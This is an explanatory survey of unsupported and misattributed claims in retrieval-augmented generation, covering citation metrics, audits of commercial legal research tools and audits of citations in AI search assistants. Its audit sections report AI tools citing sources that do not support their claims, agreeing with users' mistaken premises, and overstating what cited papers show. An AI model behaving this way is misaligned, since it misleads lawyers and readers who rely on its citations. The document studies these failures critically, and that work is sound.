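# Unsupported claims in retrieval-augmented generation

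## How retrieval-augmented generation works and what counts as an unsupported claim

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a document collection for passages related to a question, puts them into a language model's prompt and has the model write its answer from them, usually with citations. Without retrieval, the model answers from what it learned in training, which may be out of date and which readers cannot look up. Search engines that write out answers, legal research tools and many company help desks use RAG. It also looks well suited to summarising intelligence reports, where readers have to know which source each statement rests on.

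Retrieval-augmented systems still make claims that their documents do not contain, and they cite real sources for claims those sources do not support. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, observe that retrieval makes invented content less frequent but does not eliminate it, and that nothing in the text distinguishes the invented content from the rest. The design of these systems explains much of the problem.

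### From documents to an answer

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They identified three problems with models that rely on memory alone: their knowledge was hard to update, the sources of their answers could not be seen, and they sometimes produced made-up information. Retrieval clearly helped with updating. The team asked their system about 82 political offices whose holders had changed between the 2016 and 2018 copies of Wikipedia. It named about 70% of the leaders correctly with the matching copy and 12% or less with the wrong one. Retrieval also reduced made-up information. When human raters compared pairs of quiz clues on the same subject, they judged the retrieval system's clue more factual in 42.7% of pairs and the plain model's in 7.1%. This is a large improvement over a model with no documents,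 but it does not guarantee that the output is factual.

The pipeline starts by cutting. Whole documents are hard to rank precisely, and only a few would fit into a prompt, so a program splits them into passages. Lewis and colleagues split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, describe a newer collection, whose passages come from a window that slides along each document. (TREC is a long-running evaluation of search systems that the US standards institute NIST organises.)

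The next component is the index, and there are two main kinds. A keyword index scores a passage by the words it shares with the question, giving rare words more weight; BM25 is the standard formula. A vector index uses a neural network to turn each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages about similar things get similar lists. The same kind of network turns the question into a list, and the best matches are the passages whose lists are most similar to it. Neither kind is better for every task. In Lewis and colleagues' tests, the system answered 44.0% of one set of open questions correctly with a vector index and 31.8% with BM25, but BM25 was slightly better for checking statements full of names.

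Current pipelines often combine keyword and vector search. The TREC organisers' baseline fetches 1,000 passages with a keyword-style method and 1,000 with vectors, then merges the lists so that a high rank on either list moves a passage up. Language models reorder the merged list and keep the top 100. The system then pastes some number of these into the prompt. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) tested several set-ups. In the simplest, the prompt contained an instruction to write an accurate and concise answer, up to five numbered passages with their titles, and the question. As it wrote the answer, the model put passage numbers after its statements.

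It writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Lewis and colleagues give the probability of a whole answer $y$ to a question $x$ as

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \prod_i \sum_{z \in \text{top-}k} p_\eta(z \mid x)\; p_\theta(y_i \mid x, z, y_{1:i-1})$$

Here $z$ is one of the $k$ retrieved passages, and $p_\eta(z \mid x)$ is the weight the search step gives it. $p_\theta$ is the probability of the next token given the question, the passage and the tokens generated so far. A system that puts all its passages into one prompt doesn't need to sum over them, but it still picks each token from a distribution like $p_\theta$.

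The retrieved passages shift the probabilities in this formula, often a great deal, but so does everything the model learned in training, which is stored in the parameters $\theta$. No term tests whether the finished sentence follows from the passages, and nothing in the process forces it to. Gao and colleagues wrote that earlier retrieval-augmented models "do not guarantee faithfulness" to the passages.

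Lewis and colleagues found that a retrieved passage and the model's memory can each shape part of the same sentence. When their system wrote a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway, it relied on a passage that mentioned *The Sun Also Rises* to begin the title, but the passage had much less influence after the first word. The same kind of model without retrieval completed the title from memory when given the words "The Sun". The researchers also found that when no retrieved passage contained the right answer, the system still answered 11.8% of questions correctly. They counted this as an advantage over systems that can only copy text from a passage, and it is one for a quiz. But for a reader who wants every statement to come from the source documents, those correct answers are unsupported, and they are mixed in with the other 88%, which were wrong.

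### Supported, correct and misattributed

The usual test for support comes from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). A source text $P$ supports a statement $s$ if an ordinary reader would agree with the sentence "According to $P$, $s$".

An invented example shows what the test separates. Suppose a system retrieves two passages:

- Passage 1: "A storm closed the port of Varna on 9 March. The harbour master reopened it two days later."
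- Passage 2: "Dockworkers at Varna voted on 14 March to accept a 6% pay rise."

It then writes four sentences.

| Sentence in the answer | Citation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A storm closed the port of Varna on 9 March. | Passage 1 | Supported |
| The port stayed shut for a week. | Passage 1 | Contradicted |
| Varna lies on the Black Sea. | None | True, but absent from both passages |
| Dockworkers at Varna accepted a 6% pay rise. | Passage 1 | Misattributed: the support is in passage 2 |

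The sentence about the Black Sea is correct and unsupported. Any atlas confirms it, but the model did not get it from the passages, and a reader who has only the passages cannot check it. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, call such claims "baseless" and count them as failures, along with contradicted claims. They do so because the right answer can depend on a specific document. For example, whether a subscription includes priority support depends on the current policy document, regardless of what the model learned about similar plans.

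The pay-rise sentence is supported when checked against everything the system retrieved, but not when checked only against the source it cites, which is about a storm. Studies differ in which of these checks they use.

A supported claim can also be false, because its source can be wrong. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave truth out of their test and treat the quality of the source as a separate question. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a benchmark from NashNova Research, includes an example. In the benchmark, AI agents answer financial questions and auditors check each claim against a log of what the agent's tools returned. One agent wrote that inflation averaged roughly 3% a year between 1915 and 1970. The claim was supported because the agent had retrieved reading notes that gave that figure. But the book the notes were based on puts the average at about 2.5% and uses 3% only as an assumption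 about future inflation.

Real sentences are often harder to sort than the Varna ones. Mulakkayala and colleagues give the example of a claim that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison", where the source included the 15 years but no arrest date, so only half the sentence is supported. For this reason, many researchers split answers into claims small enough to check individually. A supported claim may also need some inference. Rashkin and colleagues accept that a paragraph giving only George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his first solo album supports the claim that he was 25 when it came out. How much inference to allow is a judgement, and their definition lets whoever runs the evaluation set the required level of confidence. The judge may be a trained person or, increasingly, another language model.

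"Hallucination" is a less useful word because its meaning changes from study to study. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) applies it to any claim that the evidence contradicts or fails to establish, and the auditors of commercial legal tools use a different definition. The NashNova researchers reserve it for claims that are missing from the agent's log and that outside evidence refutes. The choice of definition greatly affects the measured rate. By their definition, *AgenticFinBench* reports that 0.03% of claims by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra are hallucinations. The log does not support 16% of the model's claims, but nearly all of those are true.

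### Citation precision and citation recall

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined the two standard measures for answers with citations. Simplified slightly, they are:

$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{\text{citations that support their claim}}{\text{all citations}}$$

$$\text{citation recall} = \frac{\text{claims that their citations fully support}}{\text{all claims}}$$

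Liu and colleagues treat each sentence as one claim and count every statement about the outside world, however obvious, because readers differ in what they find obvious.

The Varna answer has three citations, one of which supports its sentence, so its precision is 33%. One of its four sentences is fully supported by its citation, so its recall is 25%. A sentence without a citation, like the one about the Black Sea, lowers recall but doesn't affect precision (*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, 2025). A system that reports only precision can therefore look careful by citing rarely. A system can also raise its recall by citing everything. If the Varna answer cited both passages after every sentence, its recall would double to 50%, but its precision would drop to 25% and the reader would have more citations to check.

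Evaluations score partial support differently. Liu and colleagues credit a citation that supports part of a sentence only if the sentence's citations together support all of it and no single citation does. The TREC assessors give any partial support half a point. A sentence whose only citation supports half of it therefore scores 0 under the first scheme and 0.5 under the second, so small differences between published figures may mean very little.

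Neither measure shows where a claim came from. The model predicts citation marks as it predicts any other token, so it can write a sentence from memory and then add the number of a passage that happens to agree. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues call this post-rationalisation in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), and report that up to 57% of citations lacked a genuine link to the passage. This may not matter to a reader checking one claim, since the passage does support it, but it matters more for predicting what the system will do when its memory and the documents disagree.

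### From claims to answers

A claim-level rate is the share of claims that are unsupported. An answer-level rate is the share of answers that contain at least one unsupported claim. The two can be far apart for the same system. If a fraction $r$ of claims is unsupported, and errors strike independently, an answer of $n$ claims contains at least one with probability

$$1-(1-r)^n$$

At $r$ = 2% and $n$ = 20 this is $1 - 0.98^{20}$, so about 33% of answers would contain at least one unsupported claim. Cutting the claim-level rate to 0.5% lowers that to about 10%.

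In practice, errors cluster rather than occurring independently, so more answers have no errors than the formula predicts. Two recent studies report both rates and the number of claims per answer, so the formula's predictions can be compared with the observed results. The "if independent" column below applies the formula to each system's average answer length.

| System | Claims per answer | Claim-level rate | Answer-level rate if independent | Answer-level rate observed |
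|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with BM25 search, questions on EU data protection law (Das and colleagues) | 17.9 | 1.5% | 24% | 20.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex CLI (*AgenticFinBench*) | 32.1 | 1.4% | 36% | 13.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code (*AgenticFinBench*) | 56.0 | 3.7% | 88% | 48.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon in Gemini CLI (*AgenticFinBench*) | 85.1 | 6.7% | over 99% | 69.6% |

The legal system's errors cluster more than they appear to in the table, where they look close to independent. Das and colleagues also list the number of unsupported claims in each answer, which total 51 across 30 of the 149 answers. If the 51 claims had been scattered at random, they would have appeared in about 43 answers. Half of the 30 answers had two or more.

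The financial rows count only "unconfirmed" claims, which the log does not support and outside evidence either refutes or cannot settle. They exclude true claims that the log does not support. About 54% of GPT-6 Astra's answers contained at least one of these true claims, so counting them would raise the share of its answers with an unsupported claim to at least 54%, four times the figure in the table.

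Unconfirmed claims in *AgenticFinBench* were concentrated in a small share of the questions. In each of the 18 set-ups, the worst tenth of questions held between 38% and 93% of them, so a reviewer who could spot those questions would catch a large share of the unconfirmed claims. The NashNova researchers also sorted the answers of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, into four groups by number of claims. The share of answers with at least one unconfirmed claim rose from 43% in the group with the fewest claims to 81% in the group with the most, even though the share of claims that were unconfirmed stayed between 3.6% and 4.6%.

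## Audits of commercial legal research tools

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns the Westlaw database, dominate legal research in the United States. Between October 2023 and January 2024, they launched chatbots that use retrieval-augmented generation to answer lawyers' questions from the companies' own collections. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) carried out the first systematic test of these products in *Hallucination-Free?*. They found that the tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions, under the paper's definition of hallucination.

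### What the vendors promised

LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext, a Thomson Reuters subsidiary, wrote that its assistant CoCounsel "does not make up facts". A Thomson Reuters official said the company avoided hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's trusted content and built-in checks. Magesh and colleagues found that none of the companies had published clear evidence for these claims.

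In a podcast interview quoted in LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024), Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management, said that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". He explained that his company did not often see "a made-up case name or a made-up statute". If hallucination means only that, his claim may well have been true. LexisNexis made a similarly narrow promise, which covered only whether a link led to a real document. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could keep that promise by citing *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question.

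### How the test worked

The researchers assembled 202 questions and registered them publicly on 22 March 2024, before the evaluation, so they could not later select the questions the tools answered badly.

| Group | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | What are the four fair use factors? |
| Specific to a jurisdiction or time | 70 | Can a private litigant in the Eighth Circuit sue under the Voting Rights Act? |
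| False premise | 22 | A request for a case in which absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels counts as theft |
| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote the majority opinion in a named case? |

"Hallucination-Free? Assessing the Reliability of Leading AI Legal Research Tools" put the same legal questions to Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI in March and April 2024, and to Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in late May. It also tested GPT-4 without retrieval, with an instruction to cite case law and avoid hedging. Westlaw's tool appears to run on GPT-4, so this comparison comes close to testing one model with and without a legal database, although Thomson Reuters publishes too little about its system to be sure.

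People with legal training graded every answer by hand. Three of them shared the answers out, and a fourth, who had only the written instructions, regraded a sample of 48. The fourth grader reached the same verdict on 85.4% of the sample, or 41 answers. Some of that agreement would have happened by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The researchers report a kappa of 0.77, which implies chance agreement of about 37%. That kappa is good for such a difficult task, but the graders still disagreed on about one answer in seven.

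Graders first marked each answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal, then looked at the citations in the correct answers. The researchers illustrate the labels with a question about whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage, which the Supreme Court recognised in *Obergefell v. Hodges*.

| Answer | Label | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell* | Correct and grounded | Accurate |
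| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning | Correct but misgrounded | Hallucinated |
| Yes, with no citation | Correct but ungrounded | Incomplete |
| No | Incorrect | Hallucinated |
| A refusal | Refusal | Incomplete |

An answer is hallucinated if it is incorrect or misgrounded. The instructions in the preprint, *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), are strict about errors, so one false statement makes the whole answer incorrect, even if that statement is irrelevant to the question. A missing court name is enough to fail the ten questions that ask for a formatted citation, though this could affect at most 5% of the questions. The instructions are more lenient about incomplete answers, which count as correct if they contain nothing false.

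In computer science, an answer is usually called "grounded" if the retrieved text supports it. Magesh and colleagues require the answer to rest on law that governs the question. If the search step returns a case from the wrong state, the answer is misgrounded even if the model summarises the case perfectly.

As a result, their hallucination rate could be higher or lower than the share of answers with an unsupported claim. In a trial question, which they left out of the results, they asked Lexis+ AI about the legal standard in abortion cases. It gave the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022, and linked to a later case that describes *Casey*. A reader who checked the answer against the linked case might well accept it. The claim is supported but false, so it is a hallucination under the study's definition. But if the model produces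 a true statement from memory and leaves it uncited, the study classes the answer as incomplete rather than hallucinated, even though the statement is unsupported.

The broader test is the right one for a lawyer. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that evaluators should apply a similar test to each important claim, asking whether the authority supports it in the relevant jurisdiction and at the relevant date. Magesh and colleagues graded whole answers, so they don't report a rate for individual claims.

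### What the tools got right and wrong

The first three columns of figures below come from the study. The fourth shows hallucinated answers as a share of all answers except incomplete ones.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% | 219 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% | 350 |
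| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | 17% | 47% | 175 |

With 202 questions, chance alone could move the hallucination rates by five or six percentage points either way. The gap between Westlaw and Lexis+ AI is too large to be explained by chance.

GPT-4, working without documents, hallucinated on a larger share of questions than any of the three tools, but it also declined fewer questions. When the researchers looked only at direct answers, those from Westlaw and Ask Practical Law AI were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Those two products seem to have improved on GPT-4 mainly by answering less often. Ask Practical Law AI had good reason to abstain, because it searches only how-to articles by Thomson Reuters' lawyers, not cases or statutes. Abstaining is useful, but it is a different benefit from the more reliable answers the vendors had advertised.

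Comparing results across studies makes the benefit of retrieval look larger than it was. For example, *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) compares the legal research tools' hallucination rates of 17% to 33% with a rate of at least 58% for general-purpose models. The 58% figure comes from an earlier study that asked different questions, so the difference between the rates doesn't measure the effect of retrieval.

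Longer answers explain part of Westlaw's high error rate, as Magesh and colleagues suggest. The formula for independent errors gives a rough estimate of how much. If Lexis+ AI had kept its error rate per word but written answers as long as Westlaw's, the share of its answers with an error, excluding incomplete answers, would have risen from 21% to about 31%. Westlaw's share was 44%, so length accounts for a bit less than half of the gap. Length can't explain the result for Ask Practical Law AI, which wrote the shortest answers and had the highest error rate on this measure.

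Hallucination rates were slightly higher for questions tied to a place or a date, but they were also high for general research questions, including those from bar exam preparation. The tools did best on questions with false premises, where Lexis+ AI and Westlaw often corrected the user's mistake. This is encouraging because a model that accepts a wrong assumption can mislead the people who know least about the law.

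### Three errors in detail

The researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge. The tool replied with *Luther v. Locke*, a January 2010 decision of a federal court in Virginia, and gave a citation. The case is real and the citation leads to it, as LexisNexis promised. But Judge Leonie Brinkema wrote the decision. It was also not notable, since the court never formally published it and only one case outside its own history has cited it.

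Magesh and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for why the search returned this case. The plaintiff's name was William Luther, and the word "judge" appears nine times in an order of about 900 words, so a search by similarity would place that text close to a question about "Judge Luther". The search step always returns its nearest matches, even when nothing in the collection answers the question, and here the model based its answer on the retrieved text.

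In a different sort of failure, Westlaw's tool cited a relevant case, *Robers v. United States*, but misstated its holding. The dispute was about how much a fraudster who obtained bank loans must repay. The tool wrote that the Supreme Court had held that when a lender receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan, this counts as a return of part of the loan money. The Court held the opposite, because the property returned must be the property the banks lost, which was the money and not the collateral.

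In several of its other reversals, Westlaw's tool reported a trial court's ruling as the result even though an appeal court had overturned it. In *Doo v. Packwood*, a California case about a ban on running a grocery store in a particular building, the trial court found the ban unenforceable and the appeal court overturned that finding. The tool reported that the ban was unenforceable. It made the same error with an Alaskan case about emotional harm from a misdiagnosis. An appeal court's opinion has to describe the ruling it rejects, so it contains sentences that look like the answer but describe the overturned ruling.

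The third error comes from *Bragg v. Linden Research*, a lawsuit about virtual property in the online world Second Life. Westlaw's tool wrote that "the court recognized participants' full intellectual property protection" for what they made there. The passage it cited reads: "Linden announced that it would recognize participants' full intellectual property protection." The court was describing an announcement by Linden, the defendant, and took no position on it.

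Nearly every word of the tool's sentence appears in the source, and the only error is who said it. This is attribution drift, in which a system states as fact what a source reports someone as saying. The sentence would pass a check for matching words, and a hurried lawyer who opened the case and searched for the phrase might also accept it.

### Where the errors came from

Each tool lists the documents it retrieved, so the researchers could compare them with the answer and judge what had gone wrong. The table shows the percentage of each tool's hallucinated answers that each cause contributed to. One answer can have several causes, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

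| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Inapplicable authority | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with the user's mistake) | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Poor retrieval means that the search step missed the best sources. When asked to define the "moral wrong doctrine", a rule about mistakes of fact in criminal law, Lexis+ AI used a source on "moral turpitude", an unrelated term that sounds similar. Sometimes a good search first requires legal reasoning to identify the issue. When asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a fatal plane crash, Ask Practical Law AI found articles on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, although the issue was negligence.

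An authority is inapplicable if it comes from the wrong court or jurisdiction, concerns the wrong statute, or is no longer good law. For example, Lexis+ AI answered a question about deadlines under a bankruptcy rule with a case about deadlines in the tax court. Reasoning errors are mistakes in reading or in drawing conclusions, as with *Bragg*.

Poor retrieval contributed to hallucinated answers at similar rates in the two leading tools, on about 8% of all questions for Lexis+ AI and 7% for Westlaw. These figures come from multiplying the percentage of hallucinations involving each cause by the tool's overall hallucination rate. By the same calculation, inapplicable authority contributed on about 6% of questions for Lexis+ AI and 8% for Westlaw, and reasoning errors on about 5% and 20%. Nearly all of the gap between the products therefore comes from Westlaw's reasoning errors, and Magesh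 and colleagues note that the documents it retrieved often seemed relevant and helpful. Perfect retrieval would probably not have prevented most of Westlaw's hallucinated answers.

These figures are rough, and those for Lexis+ AI are based on about 34 answers. The researchers could see which documents each tool had retrieved but not which excerpts reached the model, so some apparent reasoning errors may have occurred because the crucial paragraph was missing from the prompt. Telling the two apart requires experiments in which the researcher controls the text the model receives.

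The team also found that in many answers, Westlaw's tool stated a rule from an overruled or reversed case without citing the case. Westlaw marks cases that are no longer good law with a red flag. The researchers suspect that the tool writes its text first and leaves out flagged cases when it adds citations in a second pass. If they are right, this safety feature leaves readers with no link to check the statements that are most likely to be wrong.

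### The vendors' objections

Critics objected most strongly to the researchers' choice of product. The first version of the study, in May 2024, compared Lexis+ AI with Ask Practical Law AI and left out Westlaw's tool. LawNext reported complaints that the two products were not comparable, and noted that Dahn's "nearly zero" remark had been about Westlaw's tool. Greg Lambert of the law firm Jackson Walker gave Westlaw's tool a question that Ask Practical Law AI had got wrong, about why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*. Westlaw's tool correctly replied that she hadn't dissented. Thomson Reuters said in a statement, which infoDOCKET's *New Findings* (2024) reproduces, that Ask Practical Law AI was not meant for this kind of legal research. LexisNexis (2024) used the results to promote its own product.

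The comparison was lopsided, as critics said, but Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, told LawNext that his team had asked for Westlaw's tool three times and Thomson Reuters had refused. The company granted access after the first results came out. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates at Double* (2024) reported that Westlaw's tool gave accurate answers far more often than Ask Practical Law AI but also hallucinated almost twice as often.

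Thomson Reuters then objected to the study's questions. Dahn wrote on Legal Current, the company's blog, that they included types of question that "we very rarely or never see". He put the tool's accuracy in internal tests at about 90%, "based on how our customers use it", and added that the company had told customers the product could make mistakes. Magesh and colleagues accept that their questions are hard and say they don't estimate the error rate across everything lawyers ask. Only the vendors know what their customers ask. The researchers set out to test whether retrieval had solved the problem, as the vendors claimed, and they argue that lawyers most need research on difficult and unsettled questions.

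Both figures could be accurate for their own sets of questions. Outsiders can examine the study's questions and grading rules, but Thomson Reuters did not publish its own benchmark results. Even if 90% of answers are accurate, the lawyer doesn't know which ones are inaccurate.

The meaning of "hallucination" was also disputed. Jeff Pfeifer, chief product officer for LexisNexis's legal business, told LawNext that the researchers had taken "a wider position on what constitutes a hallucination" and that the company's own analysis had found a much lower rate. Dahn (2024), in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, proposed using "errors" or "inaccuracies" instead, because many people take "hallucination" to mean only fabrication. That is reasonable, but a different word doesn't make the errors less serious. The researchers argue in Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024) that a real citation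 to a source that doesn't support the claim may be worse than an invented case, because it looks authoritative. It is also harder to catch. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, points out that a free lookup tool exposes a case that doesn't exist, but it takes a careful read to spot a real case cited for the wrong point.

The strongest objection to the study today is its age. LexisNexis released a new version of Lexis+ AI in late April 2024, just after the tests, and Pfeifer said it addressed many of the problems. The researchers agree that their results don't cover that version. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* adds that the study also predates LexisNexis's January 2025 assistant, Protégé, and the version of CoCounsel that Thomson Reuters released for Westlaw in August 2025. The rates of 17% and 33% are for products from spring 2024 and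 shouldn't be quoted as current error rates.

### Later tests

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which law students did six legal tasks either without AI, with a retrieval-based product called Vincent AI, or with o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model that had no legal database. Work done with Vincent AI contained about as many hallucinations as unaided work, while work done with o1-preview contained more. These results are more favourable to retrieval than those of the 2024 audit. But the students could correct a tool's output before handing in their work, so the trial measured the combined performance of student and tool.

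In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI compared AI products with lawyers in its *VLAIR* report on legal research. Law firms supplied 200 questions with model answers, and lawyers and law librarians graded the responses without knowing who or what had written them. Three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT with web search all scored between 74% and 78% overall, while lawyers working without generative AI scored 69%. On accuracy alone, the specialist products averaged 80%, the same as ChatGPT. They scored an average of 6 points higher than ChatGPT on the quality of their sources.

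The report is good evidence that AI tools can match lawyers on typical research questions. It is weaker evidence about unsupported claims, because its scores combine accuracy, sources and presentation and don't measure how often citations fail to support their claims. When ChatGPT could not find a particular judgment or law, it said so and then often answered from memory, without relying on a document. Graders could give partial credit for such an answer, which a client might prefer to none.

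Vals AI's report omits the market leaders, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. Vals AI tests only products whose makers agree, and lets them withdraw before publication. Vendors that had signed up for legal research in an earlier round chose not to be included, and Vals AI doesn't name them. If companies tend to withdraw when they expect poor results, the published scores will make the industry's tools look better than they are. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is its customer.

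Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, tested newer tools from the two leaders, Westlaw and Lexis+ AI, on a much narrower task. Both now offer surveys that compare the law of all fifty states, Lexis+ AI through Protégé. The researchers asked the tools 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance and checked the answers against tables that lawyers at the US Department of Labor compile. Westlaw was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%. In earlier work, an ordinary retrieval system with a general-purpose model had done slightly better than both.

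Westlaw found 91% of the provisions in the official tables, but half of its yes answers were wrong. Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the provisions, but 69% of its yes answers were right. Its answers also depended on how many states the user asked about at once. When the team repeated 24 questions for three states at a time, 12 answers changed and accuracy rose from 66% to 83%.

Westlaw's false positives are often misattributions. One question was whether a state may deduct overpaid food stamps from a person's unemployment benefits. Westlaw answered yes for 21 states where the official tables had no such rule. The researchers read the statutes and found that the tool was right about one state and wrong about the other 20. For some of those 20, it had cited laws on deducting child support, and for others, laws on recovering overpaid unemployment benefits. These statutes exist and concern deductions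 from benefits, but they don't allow states to deduct overpaid food stamps.

The official tables have gaps too. Of the 181 apparent false positives from STARA, the researchers' own system, 135 were real provisions that the government's lawyers had missed. Correcting for this raised STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%. The team didn't recheck all of Westlaw's answers, but on three sample questions only 5 of its 47 apparent false positives were real provisions, so a full correction would probably not help it much. The comparison warrants some caution because members of the team built STARA, the winning system, and Westlaw's limit of 300 characters per query forced them to cut the background they gave Westlaw.

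Afane and colleagues show that newer products from both companies still make frequent mistakes on a task the companies advertise. Comparing the 58% with the 42% from 2024 does not show that Westlaw improved, because the questions and measures differ and a guesser has a fair chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly.

Reports from legal practice are consistent with this, although they can't establish an error rate. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender describes asking Westlaw's and Lexis's AI tools questions such as whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The answers sounded reasonable, but the cited cases often did not support the stated principle. A 2026 post about the Stanford study on the legal blog beSpacific discusses *U.S. v. Farris*, in which a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel,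 apparently after August 2025. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking statements of law from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

One public tracker listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations by the autumn of 2026, 1,264 of them from that year. Nobody knows how many filings used AI without incident, and Afane and colleagues report that the known cases came largely from consumer chatbots rather than commercial research platforms, so the count can't be used as an error rate for retrieval tools.

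## Audits of citations in AI search and research assistants

AI search engines and chatbots cite pages on the open web, so outsiders can check their citations without paying for a legal database. Liu, Zhang and Liang set the pattern for these audits in 2023, when they had people check answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. Citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Answers that seemed more useful tended to have worse citations. Today's products are far more capable, but recent audits still find many claims that the linked pages don't support.

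### How an audit works

An auditor collects answers to a set of questions, splits them into claims, opens each cited page and judges whether it supports the claim. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) describes SourceCheckup, a pipeline that automates these steps for medical answers. A language model turns a medical text into a question, and the system being tested answers in two or three sentences, with a link for every medical fact. Another prompt splits the answer into separate facts and drops remarks about the answer's limitations. The pipeline then compares each fact with the cited pages.

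The sources did not fully support about 50% to 90% of answers, depending on the model. Web search helped, but when GPT-4 could search, its sources still did not support about 30% of its claims, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported claim.

Each step of an audit involves choices that can change the result. For example, a link at the end of a paragraph might be meant to support only the last sentence or all of them. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) applies the link to every uncited sentence before it in the passage. That seems a fair reading of how models cite, but if the link was meant for only one sentence, the others will probably fail the check.

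Web pages also change after a system has read them. *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods*, a manual audit, relied on what each page contained when the reviewers opened it. Two reviewers independently graded whether each source fully supported, partially supported or did not support the claims it was cited for, then settled their disagreements. They counted a source that supported only the broader topic as partial support.

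Checking claims by hand is slow, especially in long reports on specialist subjects. *DeepFact* (2026) found that even experts became slower and less reliable when a claim lay slightly outside their field, and that some claims could take hours. Most large audits therefore now use a language model as the judge, so their results also depend on how often the model misjudges a claim.

### Kinds of misattribution

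The simplest kind of unsupported citation is one whose source doesn't mention the claim. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU and BBC, 2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and its members, contains many examples. Perplexity wrote that the German news programme Tagesschau "describes Orbán's rule as authoritarian and illiberal", but the Tagesschau page it cited contains no such description. A reader has to go through the whole page to discover this, because no single sentence shows the claim to be wrong.

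A model can also draw a false conclusion from a source that doesn't address the question. A Georgian broadcaster's site had nothing about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. Perplexity correctly noted this, but then wrongly concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not made one.

Sometimes the source contradicts the claim. In *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written investment research, one report stated that the UK's competition regulator closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024. The government page it cited gives the closing date as 3 November. ChatGPT also got the timing wrong when it wrote that Merseyside Police reopened a murder investigation after a court cleared Peter Sullivan, who had spent more than 38 years in prison. According to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation began during his appeal. The BBC journalist who reviewed the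 answer called it "materially unfair to Merseyside Police".

A cited source may also support only a weaker claim than the one made. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked current models whether anyone had already studied certain research questions. One was whether knowing a few of a person's earlier choices helps a model predict which private details they will reveal when chatting. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol replied, "Yes—substantially, though your exact setting may still be open", and cited a paper on simulating people's privacy decisions. That paper is relevant, but it tested other settings and used much more of each person's history.

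Overstatement of this kind was common in Zyskind's test, which used 40 questions from newly accepted conference papers. The models could not have seen these papers in training, and Zyskind kept them out of the search results. The models claimed 43 times that an earlier paper answered the question or fell short by only one main element. In 34 of those cases, a separate check found that the paper differed in several main elements or was even further off. When Zyskind asked the models to check the papers individually, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong claims they had made in ordinary answers, so they could evidently detect most of these overstatements.

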